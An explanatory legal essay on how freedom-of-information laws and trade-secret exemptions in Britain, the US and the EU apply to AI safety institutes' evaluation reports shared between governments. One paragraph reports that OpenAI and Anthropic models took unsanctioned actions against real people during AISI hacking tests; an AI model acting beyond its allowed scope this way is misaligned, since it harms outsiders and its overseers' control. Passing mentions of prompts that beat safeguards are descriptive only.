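# Public-records laws, trade-secret exemptions and leaks when governments share AI evaluation results

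## Who holds AI evaluation results and how public-records laws reach them

Several governments test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or with biological weapons, often before the developer releases them. The scores, transcripts, analysis and reports from this testing are government records. Most of these governments also have a public-records law, often called a freedom-of-information or access-to-documents law, which gives people a right to obtain documents that public bodies hold. A journalist or a competitor can therefore request the results. If the testing government has given a copy to a partner government, they can also request it there, where a different law applies and different officials decide.

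How much anyone could obtain through public-records laws depends on what the files contain and whose files they are. The same two factors determine whether the prospect of disclosure explains why developers are wary of letting results be shared.

### What a test leaves in the files

The technical report on OpenAI's o1 model is a good example. The American and British AI safety institutes, as they were then called, each tested the model before its release in December 2024 and wrote up the results together (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The records from a test like this fall into four layers, according to who produced them and why.

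Some of the material comes from the developer, who provides access to the model and any documents that explain it. For o1, the institutes had limited-time access to a version without some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. Developers frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency. Repeated refusals would prevent evaluators from measuring what the model can do. Access through a login may leave little on a government server, but closer partnerships leave more. Google DeepMind's partnership with UK AISI, for example, includes shared data access, according to the institute.

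Most of the records are raw outputs and scores. The institute's software gives the model a task, runs whatever command the model writes, feeds the result back and repeats. On one public set of 40 hacking challenges, US AISI let o1 try each challenge ten times with up to 100 messages a try, or as many as 40,000 messages for one model on one benchmark. The main result was that o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed, so its transcripts also reveal test questions that are not public. Other methods produce other kinds of records. *Our First Year*, a 2024 account by the British institute's director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, describes experts probing a model in depth and trials in which novices attempt a potentially harmful task with AI help.

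Analysis is the institute's judgement of what the outputs mean. For o1, specialists from US AISI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency read transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model might manage in real operations. The analysis also includes caveats. The early version of o1 had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adapted their own software and warned that a version better tuned for tools might score higher. Someone who obtained only the 45% score would lack the context needed to interpret it.

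Correspondence covers everything around the test, including the agreement with the developer, emails about access and timing, drafts, and the developer's objections. The two institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before the release and worked together to interpret them. Exchanges like these leave records even when the final report is public.

The layers matter because laws often protect information a company submitted more strongly than information a government found out for itself. A transcript is hard to classify because the developer's model wrote the answers, but government staff set the questions and ran the test.

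### The institutes and their place in government

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) was set up in 2023 and, by its own count, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about its first two years. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that responsibility for it would move to the Cabinet Office. UK AISI's official page, *AI Security Institute*, now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, so requests for its records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 (the UK Act) go there. The old department's functions were divided among several others, so someone looking for emails from 2024 may first have to find out which department inherited them.

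The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed again in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

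By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson confirmed that updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. NIST noted that evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements also support testing in classified environments. Several U.S. agencies may therefore hold copies of the same result, and each answers records requests for its own files.

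In October 2026, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move could affect which records the public can obtain, because the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers only agencies, and courts do not count the president's immediate staff or White House units that only advise the president as agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy does count as one. FOIA would still cover a report on NIST's servers, whoever else reads it, but might not cover a memo about that report that a presidential adviser wrote and kept.

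The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so requests for its records go to the Commission under the EU's access-to-documents regulation. AISI and CAISI see unreleased models because developers agree to it, but the AI Office helps enforce the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models. Its files may therefore include information that developers did not volunteer.

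All three belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members as of July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

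Membership does not guarantee the ten governments access to every result. The network's founding statement suggested only that cooperation "may include" sharing relevant information and exchanging evaluations, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS. The network's first guidance document, finished in 2026, is about method. However, AISI's findings do feed into daily work with AI companies, national security partners and "international counterparts", according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). After AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

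### What a public-records law reaches

Each government's public-records law generally covers what that government holds, largely regardless of who wrote it. The UK Act covers information that a public authority holds, FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls, and the EU regulation covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received. If AISI sends a report to five partner governments, five more laws apply to it. A British refusal to release the report does not bind Canadian officials. If they release it, it is more or less public everywhere, because the requester can post it online the same afternoon.

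A body that holds a record may not have to release it, because every public-records law has exemptions, the legal grounds on which a body may or must refuse. Some exemptions protect a class of record, and the body can invoke them for any document that fits the description without showing that release would hurt anyone. Others require proof of harm. The UK Act's section on commercial information has both kinds. A trade secret (roughly, valuable information that its owner takes care to keep secret) qualifies for exemption without proof of harm, while other commercial information qualifies only if release would damage somebody's commercial interests, or would be likely to. This matters for a hacking score because it is much easier to argue that publishing a bad score would lose a developer customers than to argue that the score is a trade secret.

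For some exemptions, officials must then apply a public-interest test, weighing the case for disclosure against the harm. Where the test applies under the UK Act, they must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is greater. Under the EU regulation, they must withhold commercial information unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the exemptions for public security and international relations have no such test. FOIA has no general public-interest test for trade secrets, but since 2016 an agency can withhold a record only if it foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects or if a law forbids release.

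All three laws also normally require the body to release the rest of a report if only part of it is exempt. For an evaluation report, the body will therefore usually have to decide which paragraphs to redact.

The developer supplied some of the information, but it is a third party that neither made the request nor holds the record, and it does not decide whether the record is released. A US agency will generally notify a company before releasing its confidential commercial information, and the company can object and then sue. The Commission consults the third party unless it is already clear whether the record can be released. British guidance encourages consultation, but the department makes the decision, and the company cannot appeal to the Information Commissioner, the regulator that hears requesters' complaints. Marking every page "confidential" helps show what the parties expected, but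 it does not override a statute.

Sharing between governments weakens the developer's position in practice. When AISI sends a report abroad, the foreign recipient sees AISI as the supplier. Its officials may consult AISI but not the developer, with which they may have had no dealings.

### A report in three sets of files

Suppose that a US developer gives AISI a model two months before launch, with the safeguards switched off in one version. AISI tests it and writes a report. The report describes the model's design, using the developer's own documents. It prints scores and stretches of transcript, including a prompt that got past the safeguards. It concludes that the model could break into a small company's network unaided, and it attaches the emails in which the developer promised a fix. AISI sends copies to CAISI and to the EU AI Office. A journalist, an Irish citizen working in London,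 then asks all three for the report. (The journalist's passport matters only in Brussels. Anyone may use the British and American acts, while the EU regulation gives its right to EU citizens and residents and leaves other people to the institutions' discretion.)

Some of the report's contents would hurt the developer if disclosed, and some would hurt other people. Rivals would want the design details and early news of an unannounced product. The product is secret only until launch, but the design details may stay valuable for longer. The prompt is dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness it exploits, and perhaps afterwards if it also works on other models. Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder to classify, because a transcript from a biology test could contain usable instructions, whereas a score is mostly a warning.

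Even in a piece that UK AISI describes as a case for "maximum transparency", Canada's institute favours withholding sensitive datasets on weapons and hacking, along with what testers learn about getting past safeguards. The aim is to prevent misuse and contamination, in which later models train on public test questions and their scores stop meaning much. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes a selection of results, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. These secrets belong to the institute rather than the developer, so an exemption designed for companies' trade secrets does not obviously cover them.

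Scores themselves seem less sensitive, at least when the institutes choose when to publish them. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But Kimi K3 was already on the market and its developer was a foreign rival, so this is weak evidence of how the institutes would treat an American company's unreleased model.

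There is a serious case for letting the journalist see the report. AISI never endorses a model as safe and cannot publish everything it finds, as Ilott and Leung explained, so when a model launches, customers don't know what the government's testers found. In the United States, critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on CAISI carried by ABC News. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so checking for such changes would require the underlying records.

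Testing sometimes affects outsiders. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests (MLex, *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026). If AISI had not disclosed this, a records request would have been one of the few ways for the people affected to learn what happened.

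AISI's conclusions and the emails are probably the most useful pages for the journalist, because they can show whether the government found something serious, whether it told the developer, and whether the developer fixed it before launch. The page with the prompt that beat the safeguards is the most dangerous in the report and contains none of this information. It is harder to decide whether to release the transcripts, because people need them both to check AISI's judgement and to copy the attack.

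## The US trade-secret exemption and test results a government produces itself

If the journalist's request for the AISI report reached CAISI, officials there would probably turn first to Exemption 4 of FOIA, which protects business information. It covers "trade secrets", and also "commercial or financial information" that the agency "obtained from a person" and that is "privileged or confidential". Courts traditionally read FOIA's exemptions narrowly, but Varadarajan (2024), in a law-review essay, counts Exemption 4 among those that recent decisions have widened. The biggest change was a 2019 Supreme Court ruling on the word "confidential", but it did not change the "obtained from a person" requirement, which is the main obstacle for an agency that wants to withhold scores from its own tests.

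### Trade secrets and commercial information

Requesters may always bring FOIA suits in Washington, so the rulings of the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, matter a great deal. In 1983 the court defined a trade secret narrowly as valuable know-how, such as a design or a formula, that a business keeps secret, uses to make its goods, and developed through innovation or substantial effort. The secret must relate directly to production. The court preferred this to an older definition that covered almost anything that gives a firm an edge over its competitors, according to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, which covers case law up to the end of 2022.

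The 1983 definition covers blueprints and drug formulas but not facts about how a finished product performs. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets, because they concerned the end product rather than how the manufacturer made it. A model's architecture and training methods resemble the blueprints, so CAISI could defend withholding the pages that describe them. A statement that the model solved 45% of a set of hacking challenges is much more like the airbag data.

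Information that is not a trade secret can still qualify for the exemption if it is commercial or financial. Judges give those words their ordinary meaning, and a record usually counts as commercial if the company that supplied it has a commercial interest in it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that safety reports on nuclear power plants were commercial, even though a nonprofit institute had submitted them, because their release could affect the fortunes of the institute's member utilities. A report on how easily users can defeat an AI model's safeguards looks similar.

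Some recent rulings are stricter, though. The D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that information must be commercial in itself, and that the commercial consequences of releasing it are not enough. In 2021 a federal judge in New York refused to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the government had not shown that the information was closely connected to sales, profits or similar matters. A judge in Washington held in 2013 that damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial. In May 2026 the Sixth Circuit found that only some of the documents withheld by a federally owned power utility were commercial or financial, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Energy & Policy Inst. v. Tennessee Valley Auth* (2026).

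A coding score is easy to call commercial because companies buy models to write code. A finding that a model could help somebody make a pathogen is harder to call commercial, because the developer isn't selling that ability. The developer could reply that corporate customers avoid models with alarming test results. That is probably true, but it concerns the consequences of disclosure rather than whether the finding itself is commercial.

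### What "confidential" means

For most of FOIA's history, a company that wanted its information withheld had to show that disclosure would cause harm. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that commercial information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the same court limited that test to information that companies were required to supply. Information they supplied voluntarily was confidential as long as they did not customarily release it to the public.

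The Supreme Court replaced the 1974 test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in from food stamps. The trial judge ordered disclosure, finding that any competitive harm to the stores would not be substantial. The department decided not to appeal, according to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), a case note from a food and drug law society. A grocers' trade association therefore joined the case and appealed instead. It lost in the appeals court but won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three.

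Writing for the majority, Justice Gorsuch relied on the ordinary meaning of "confidential" in 1966, when Congress passed FOIA. Dictionaries of the time defined it as "private" or "secret", with no mention of competitive harm. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary, because the Department of Agriculture had long promised retailers to keep their data private.

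Lower courts have answered this open question differently. According to the Department of Justice guide, judges in the federal trial court in Washington treat the absence of a promise as one factor among several, while some judges elsewhere have assumed that a promise is required. An implied promise can be enough. But a company generally loses its claim if the agency told it in advance that the information would become public.

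In 2023, the D.C. Circuit considered how specific such a warning has to be, in a suit over the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft and later recertified a modified version. A passengers' group, Flyers Rights, requested the documents behind that decision (Tatel, 2023). Both the FAA and Boeing had promised to be transparent about the process. The court held that these generic promises fell "far short" of a commitment to release the disputed documents, according to *Court opinion issued June 30, 2023* (Blutstein, 2023). General statements by CAISI about openness would therefore probably not remove a developer's protection, but a clause in the developer's agreement saying that CAISI will publish the scores might.

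The 2019 ruling helped AI developers less than it helped grocers, because developers let CAISI test their models voluntarily, and the easier 1992 standard already applied in Washington to what they supplied. Developers still have to show that they actually keep the information private. Courts look at who inside the company can see it, whether the documents carry restrictive markings and whether the company requires confidentiality agreements. They want sworn statements with specific facts, and several judges have refused to rely on unsworn letters from companies. A developer that publishes its own hacking scores in a launch document would struggle to claim that those scores are secret.

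Scores that CAISI calculates fit this test badly. The Supreme Court asked how the "owner" of the information treats it, but a developer may never have seen the complete results, let alone restricted access to them.

The exemption also covers "privileged" information, which in practice mostly means a company's exchanges with its lawyers. In 1987 a Washington trial court extended the category to a company's critical evaluation of itself. That ruling might help a developer protect an internal safety review it had shared with CAISI, though a single old trial-court decision is weak precedent.

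### The harm an agency must foresee

The 2016 amendment to FOIA brought back a harm requirement. An agency must generally foresee harm from a release before it withholds exempt information. The Supreme Court did not say in 2019 how this requirement applied to Exemption 4.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, was the first appeals court to address the issue. Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, had asked for the government's records on a neuromuscular disease drug that had won accelerated approval. The agencies produced more than 45,000 pages, some with redactions, according to Justia's *Seife v. FDA, et al* (2022). The court held that the relevant harm is to the submitting company's commercial or financial interests, and it upheld the redactions. The harm must be real but no longer has to be "substantial", as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *Second Circuit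 Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of "Competitive Harm"* (2022).

Trial judges disagree about how much the 2016 amendment requires. A Washington judge wrote in 2019 that an agency should explain how disclosure would cause genuine harm to the company's business and so discourage others from submitting similar information. That same year, a judge in northern California held that the loss of privacy is itself the harm. On that view, the amendment adds almost nothing, because any release of private information makes it less private.

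CAISI could fairly easily satisfy even the stricter Washington version for documents that a developer gave it. Its testing depends on voluntary cooperation, so it can plausibly argue that disclosure would drive developers away. Courts have been receptive to similar arguments. In a 2022 case about the Federal Communications Commission, the judge thought it reasonable to fear that companies would become less candid, but found the agency's evidence too vague to win at that stage. In September 2025, a Washington judge let the road-safety regulator withhold information it had received from Tesla, even though the requester disputed that the information was confidential and that releasing it would cause harm, according to the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025).

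The argument should weaken with time. Before a launch, rivals could learn from the scores what the new model can do. A year later, customers have tried the model and the developer may have replaced it twice, so CAISI would struggle to name a business interest that releasing the old scores could still harm.

### The hearing-aid case

All of this assumes that the government obtained the information from someone else. The ruling on that point closest to AI testing concerns hearing aids and is more than fifty years old.

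The Veterans Administration (VA) bought hearing aids for former soldiers. From 1955 it invited manufacturers to send in samples, had the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST, the parent body of CAISI) test them, and used the results to decide which models to buy. The tests produced raw scores for properties such as harmonic distortion and signal-to-noise ratio. A formula that the VA kept secret then combined these into a single quality score for each model.

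In 1967 Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, asked the VA for the raw scores, the quality scores and the formula. The VA invoked Exemption 4, among others. In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin*, Judge Croake (1969) rejected the Exemption 4 claim. He reasoned that the VA had obtained only the hearing aids from outside, and that government staff had produced the data with government expertise and equipment. He did not think it mattered that the manufacturers had supplied the samples free, because the records would clearly have been the VA's own if it had bought the hearing aids in a shop.

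The parallel with AI testing is close. The developer lends CAISI a model, and CAISI's staff choose the tasks, run them and count the successes. Under Croake's reasoning, the resulting scores are the government's information, so Exemption 4 does not apply to them even if they are secret or commercially sensitive.

Consumers Union got only some of the records it wanted, because Croake believed that a judge could still refuse to order disclosure of non-exempt records if disclosure would do significantly more harm than good. He ordered the VA to release the raw scores, which laypeople would not understand but professionals could use. He let the VA keep the quality scores because buyers might assume that the top-ranked hearing aid was best for them, even though different kinds of hearing loss need different devices. He also let it keep the formula, because manufacturers could use it to design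 hearing aids that did well on the test. AI institutes have a similar worry when they keep test questions private.

Consumers Union appealed, and Judge Anderson of the appeals court took up the refused items in 1971. Courts have since mostly declined to let agencies withhold records on grounds that Congress did not list, so an agency today should not count on a judge to weigh the matter as Croake did.

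Although a trial judge's 1969 decision does not bind other courts, appeals courts have adopted its main point, that Exemption 4 does not cover information the government generates itself. The D.C. Circuit did so in 1980, and the Second Circuit relied on the principle in a case from the financial crisis.

In 2008 the news company Bloomberg asked the Federal Reserve Board which banks had taken emergency loans, how much they had borrowed and what collateral they had posted. The Board answered that this information came from the borrowers, since the loans reflected what they had asked for. Chief Judge Jacobs (2010) disagreed in *Bloomberg, L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*. He reasoned that a loan did not exist until a Federal Reserve Bank approved it, so its record showed what the government had done. Readers could infer a good deal about a bank from its loan, but the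 court held that this did not mean the government had obtained the information from the bank.

The Board also argued that disclosure would frighten banks away from emergency lending and undermine the programme. Jacobs called these arguments "plausible, and forcefully made", and told the Board to take them to Congress. CAISI would face the same difficulty if it argued that releasing its scores would end voluntary testing. That may be a good reason for an exemption, but the scores would still be the government's own information rather than information from a company.

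The Bloomberg ruling fits AI scores imperfectly. Jacobs stressed that the request was for a record of the government's own executive actions, but a test score measures someone else's product. The hearing-aid case is closer on the facts but has less authority.

### When the government's analysis still counts as the company's information

Exemption 4 can still protect information from outside the government when an agency summarises or reworks it in its own document. Courts have applied this to contractors' figures in a government audit and to a ratio that a safety agency calculated from numbers employers had supplied. In a 2007 case about a mine, the judge found that the government's research had "piggyback[ed]" so heavily on the company's data that it was not truly independent.

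The FAA won the 737 MAX case partly on this ground. Some of the pages contained comments by FAA officials, but the comments drew on information from Boeing, and experts could have used them to work out what Boeing had submitted. The court noted that an agency can often release its comments after removing the company's information, but it accepted that the FAA did not have to do so here (*Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA*, 2023, via Justia).

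CAISI could cite *Lion Raisins Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2004) as protecting even the government's own measurements, but it would be relying on a point that the court never discussed. Federal inspectors took samples from packers' production lines and recorded the raisins' weight, colour, sugar content and moisture. Lion Raisins, a packer, asked for its competitors' inspection sheets and lost. The Department of Justice guide cites the decision as authority that inspectors' observations can be "obtained from a person", but Judge Tashima did not analyse that phrase. His opinion on the competitors' sheets is about whether Lion could use them to estimate its rivals' output and underbid them.

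Most of these cases depend on whether a reader could work back from the government's document to something the company supplied. An agency can sort much of an evaluation report by this test. CAISI could redact a paragraph on the model's architecture even though its own staff wrote it, because the facts came from the developer. It could probably also redact a comment like "the safeguard fails because it checks only the final answer" if the developer had explained the safeguard to the testers. The case for redacting it would be much weaker if the testers had discovered this by experiment. A success rate alone usually reveals nothing the developer supplied.

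It is harder to say whether transcripts of a model's answers count as obtained from a person. The answers could be compared to the hearing-aid sounds that the VA measured, and the comparison seems stronger the more the government's prompts and software shaped what the model wrote. But a hearing aid does not produce sentences, and in many tests the model runs on the developer's computers, so the government receives the answers from a company's servers. The developer could also cite a 2003 ruling about power plants, in which information that agency staff got by interviewing company employees counted as obtained from a person. CAISI's questions and the model's answers look a little like an interview. None of the rulings in the guide involves a machine that answers questions, so a judge could reasonably decide either way.

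The fact that a company submitted a model is easier to protect than the result. In a 2021 case about oil refineries that had asked for exemptions from fuel rules, a Washington judge held that a refinery's status as an applicant was information obtained from a person, but distinguished this from the outcome of the application. An earlier ruling protected the names of companies in a pilot security programme. CAISI might therefore be able to withhold the name of a developer whose unreleased model it had tested, but have to disclose the model's score. The score would tend to identify the developer, however, if only one company could have built a model that good.

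Agreements between CAISI and developers raise a similar problem, because both sides wrote them. In 2016 a New York judge ordered the release of contract terms for immigration detention centres because the government had negotiated and agreed to them. A Washington judge had earlier protected a negotiated royalty rate, reasoning that the company was the ultimate source. In a pending case, a transparency group wants to know how much each inventor at the National Institutes of Health received from the royalties that companies pay to license their work. Judicial Watch's *American Transparency v HHS* (2026), a brief for the requester, argues that the agency's analysis and calculations "materially transform" the company's royalty figure into the agency's own information. If the court agrees, requesters could make the same argument about a score that CAISI calculates from thousands of transcripts.

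CAISI would have to make these distinctions record by record. When a requester sues, the agency normally produces a withholding index, a list that describes each withheld record and names the exemption claimed. In 2015 a judge ordered the Treasury to revise its index because he could not tell which information the Treasury had generated and which had come from outside.

### Results from a foreign government

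Under FOIA, a "person" is any individual or organisation other than a US federal agency. The Fifth Circuit held in 1977 that this includes foreign government agencies. Croake explained that federal agencies are excluded because officials could otherwise make information secret simply by passing it from one agency to another with a promise of confidentiality.

If AISI tests a model in London and sends CAISI the score, CAISI has obtained the score from a person, but it has not if the National Security Agency runs the same test and sends the same score. AISI's score can qualify even though it concerns an American company and not AISI itself, because the D.C. Circuit held in 1980 that the information need not relate to the affairs of whoever supplied it. A joint report like the one on o1 could therefore contain British results that meet the requirement of being obtained from a person and American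 results that do not.

AISI's results would still have to be commercial and confidential, and CAISI would still have to foresee harm from releasing them. AISI keeps most of its results private, which supports the claim that they are confidential. But the Second Circuit described the relevant harm as damage to the submitter's commercial interests, and a British government body has almost none. A court would have to consider the developer's interests instead, for which there is some precedent. In a 2001 case, a judge in Colorado held that an Apache tribe could not claim confidentiality for oil and gas data it had collected for the government, but that the companies the data came from could.

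### The research-agreement statute

Congress has closed the hearing-aid gap by statute for some joint research. Federal laboratories may sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, and the company contributes resources of its own. The statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), protects two kinds of information under such an agreement.

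The laboratory must not disclose confidential commercial information that the company supplies. Exemption 4 usually allows the agency to withhold this information anyway, but here withholding is mandatory. More unusually, the laboratory's director may shield results that would have been trade secrets or confidential commercial information if the company had supplied them. This protection can last up to five years after the research produces the results, and the statute expressly allows the director to exempt them from FOIA.

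So officials must judge CAISI's score as if it came from the developer, which removes the obstacle that defeated the VA. The score must still qualify as commercial and confidential, and a finding about pathogens might fail for the same reasons it might fail under Exemption 4. The five-year protection period is also much longer than the commercial life of most AI models, so a protected score would be mainly of historical interest by the time the period ended.

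It is not publicly clear whether CAISI's agreements with developers use this statute. NIST knows this kind of research agreement well, and in 2023 it told prospective members of an AI safety consortium that they would have to sign one. But when it announced its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it called them memoranda of understanding. That label does not settle the question. Nor does NIST's later description of its arrangements as voluntary agreements, since research agreements are voluntary too. A requester might also argue that checking a company's product before launch is not research and development. CAISI could fairly answer that working out how to measure these abilities is a large part of its job.

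Before signing, the most important thing for a developer to find out is probably which form of agreement it is entering, because the same hacking score could be releasable under one form and exempt until 2031 under another. The director's power is also discretionary, so a cautious developer would want the agreement to say that CAISI will use it.

### What a developer can do

A developer's first protection is advance notice. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, generally requires agencies to notify a company before releasing its information. The agency must give the company reasonable time to object, and must explain its decision in writing if it releases the information anyway. Federal officials still train FOIA staff in these requirements. *Confidential Commercial Information* (Holzerland and Smith, 2022), for example, comes from a training for an association of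 records professionals.

The order applies to records that a submitter provided to the government. A report that CAISI wrote about its own tests may not qualify unless it contains information from the developer, so the order does not guarantee that the developer will hear about the request. The order also counts foreign governments as submitters. If CAISI planned to release a report from AISI, the notice would go to the UK government, and the developer would depend on AISI to pass it on. A simple remedy for both problems is to promise the developer notice in the testing agreement.

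A company that gets notice should explain how it kept the information private and what assurances the agency gave, according to Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4*. The company no longer has to prove substantial competitive harm, but after the Seife ruling it would be unwise to leave harm out, because the agency needs facts to show that it foresees harm.

If the agency refuses the request and the requester sues, the developer can ask to join the case. Companies have good reason not to leave the defence to the government. The grocers in the 2019 case would have lost if their association had not stepped in after the Department of Agriculture gave up. A group of banks joined the Federal Reserve's appeal in the Bloomberg case, and the drug company Sarepta joined the Seife case.

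If the agency decides to release the information, the company can try to stop it with a reverse-FOIA suit, which is based on *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler, a government contractor, wanted to block the release of reports about its employment of women and minorities. The Supreme Court held that FOIA itself gave Chrysler no right to do this, because the exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require it. A company can instead ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, and argue that disclosure would be illegal. The Supreme Court did not finally resolve Chrysler's dispute, which went back to the lower courts and then, in January 1980, to the agency, according to the Department of Justice's list of such suits.

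The Trade Secrets Act is the law that usually makes disclosure illegal. Federal officials who disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or various financial details without legal authority commit a crime, punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that the Act covers at least everything that FOIA's Exemption 4 covers, so an agency that may withhold information under that exemption usually must withhold it. The 2019 ruling may have changed this by making Exemption 4 broader than the Act. The Ninth Circuit noted the question in 2022 but did not resolve it.

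If a score falls outside Exemption 4, FOIA requires its disclosure unless another exemption applies. The Trade Secrets Act does not prevent that disclosure, because a disclosure that FOIA requires is authorised by law. In the 2022 case the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a report outside Exemption 4 was necessarily also outside the Trade Secrets Act. Croake had reached a similar result for the hearing aids, noting that anyone with the right equipment could have run the tests. A rival cannot run its own tests on an unreleased AI model, so a developer has a better argument than the hearing-aid makers that the results are secret, but it must still show that the government got them from somebody else.

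## Other US exemptions: classified, statutory and foreign-government information

Once CAISI has AISI's report, Exemption 4 covers at most the parts that are commercial and confidential. It gives little protection to a warning about pathogens, emails between the two institutes, or scores that CAISI calculated itself. CAISI would have to protect these under another exemption. Exemption 1 covers classified records, Exemption 3 covers information that a separate statute makes secret, and Exemption 5 covers the government's internal deliberations. Whether any of them applies can depend on which US government office received the report first.

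### Classifying a partner's report

Exemption 1 protects records that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, under criteria the president sets by executive order. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets an authorised official classify information that the government owns or controls if it falls into one of eight listed categories and the official can describe how its release could be expected to damage national security.

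"Foreign government information" is one of the eight categories. It includes anything a foreign government provides expecting the United States to keep the information or its source confidential, so the British need not have classified the report themselves. The order also presumes that unauthorised disclosure of such information damages national security. An American official could therefore classify an AISI report with fairly innocuous contents, because the harm comes from breaking a confidence as well as from what readers might learn.

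The category also includes information that the United States produces under a joint arrangement with a foreign government, if the arrangement requires confidentiality. That could cover CAISI's half of a joint test, which Exemption 4 protects less than the other half. Results that the United States produces alone might fit a different category, such as scientific matters relating to national security or weapons of mass destruction. For example, a finding that a model gives real help with a pathogen would be fairly easy to classify, even though it is hard to call commercial information.

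But Exemption 1 applies only if someone has classified the information. If AISI sends its report by ordinary email and it stays on NIST's unclassified servers, the exemption does not apply, however sensitive the contents are. Officials may still classify a record after a journalist has asked for it, but the order then requires them to consider each document individually, with a senior official taking part or directing the work. Judges usually defer to an agency that has followed the procedure.

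The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, so they could not classify a coding score just to protect the developer's sales. Classification also makes a report much less useful. Only people with security clearances and a need to see the report may read it, on approved systems, and the engineers who have to fix the model may not have clearances. CAISI can work this way because its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, but classification would be a burdensome way to protect every result a partner shares.

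### The statute that leaves out Commerce

Exemption 3 incorporates secrecy rules from other laws. The other law must either leave the agency no choice about withholding, or set particular criteria for withholding or identify particular types of information to withhold. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. Courts have accepted a wide range of such laws. A Justice Department table includes one that protects the names of employees who complain to an inspector general and another that protects some officials' financial disclosure reports.

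A developer would generally prefer this exemption to Exemption 4 because the information does not have to be commercial unless the other law requires it, and the 2016 rule that an agency must foresee harm from disclosure does not apply.

Congress passed a law in 2000 that looks well suited to AISI's report. Section 130c of Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Armed Forces*) lets certain officials withhold from the public sensitive information that came from foreign governments. The official must determine that a foreign government supplied the information or helped to produce it, and that this government is itself keeping it from the public. The government's written statement is enough to establish the second point. One of three other conditions must also hold: the government asked in writing for secrecy, it supplied the information on condition of secrecy, or the information belongs to a category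 that the official's regulations list because releasing it would make similar information harder to get. AISI could meet these requirements with a one-page covering letter.

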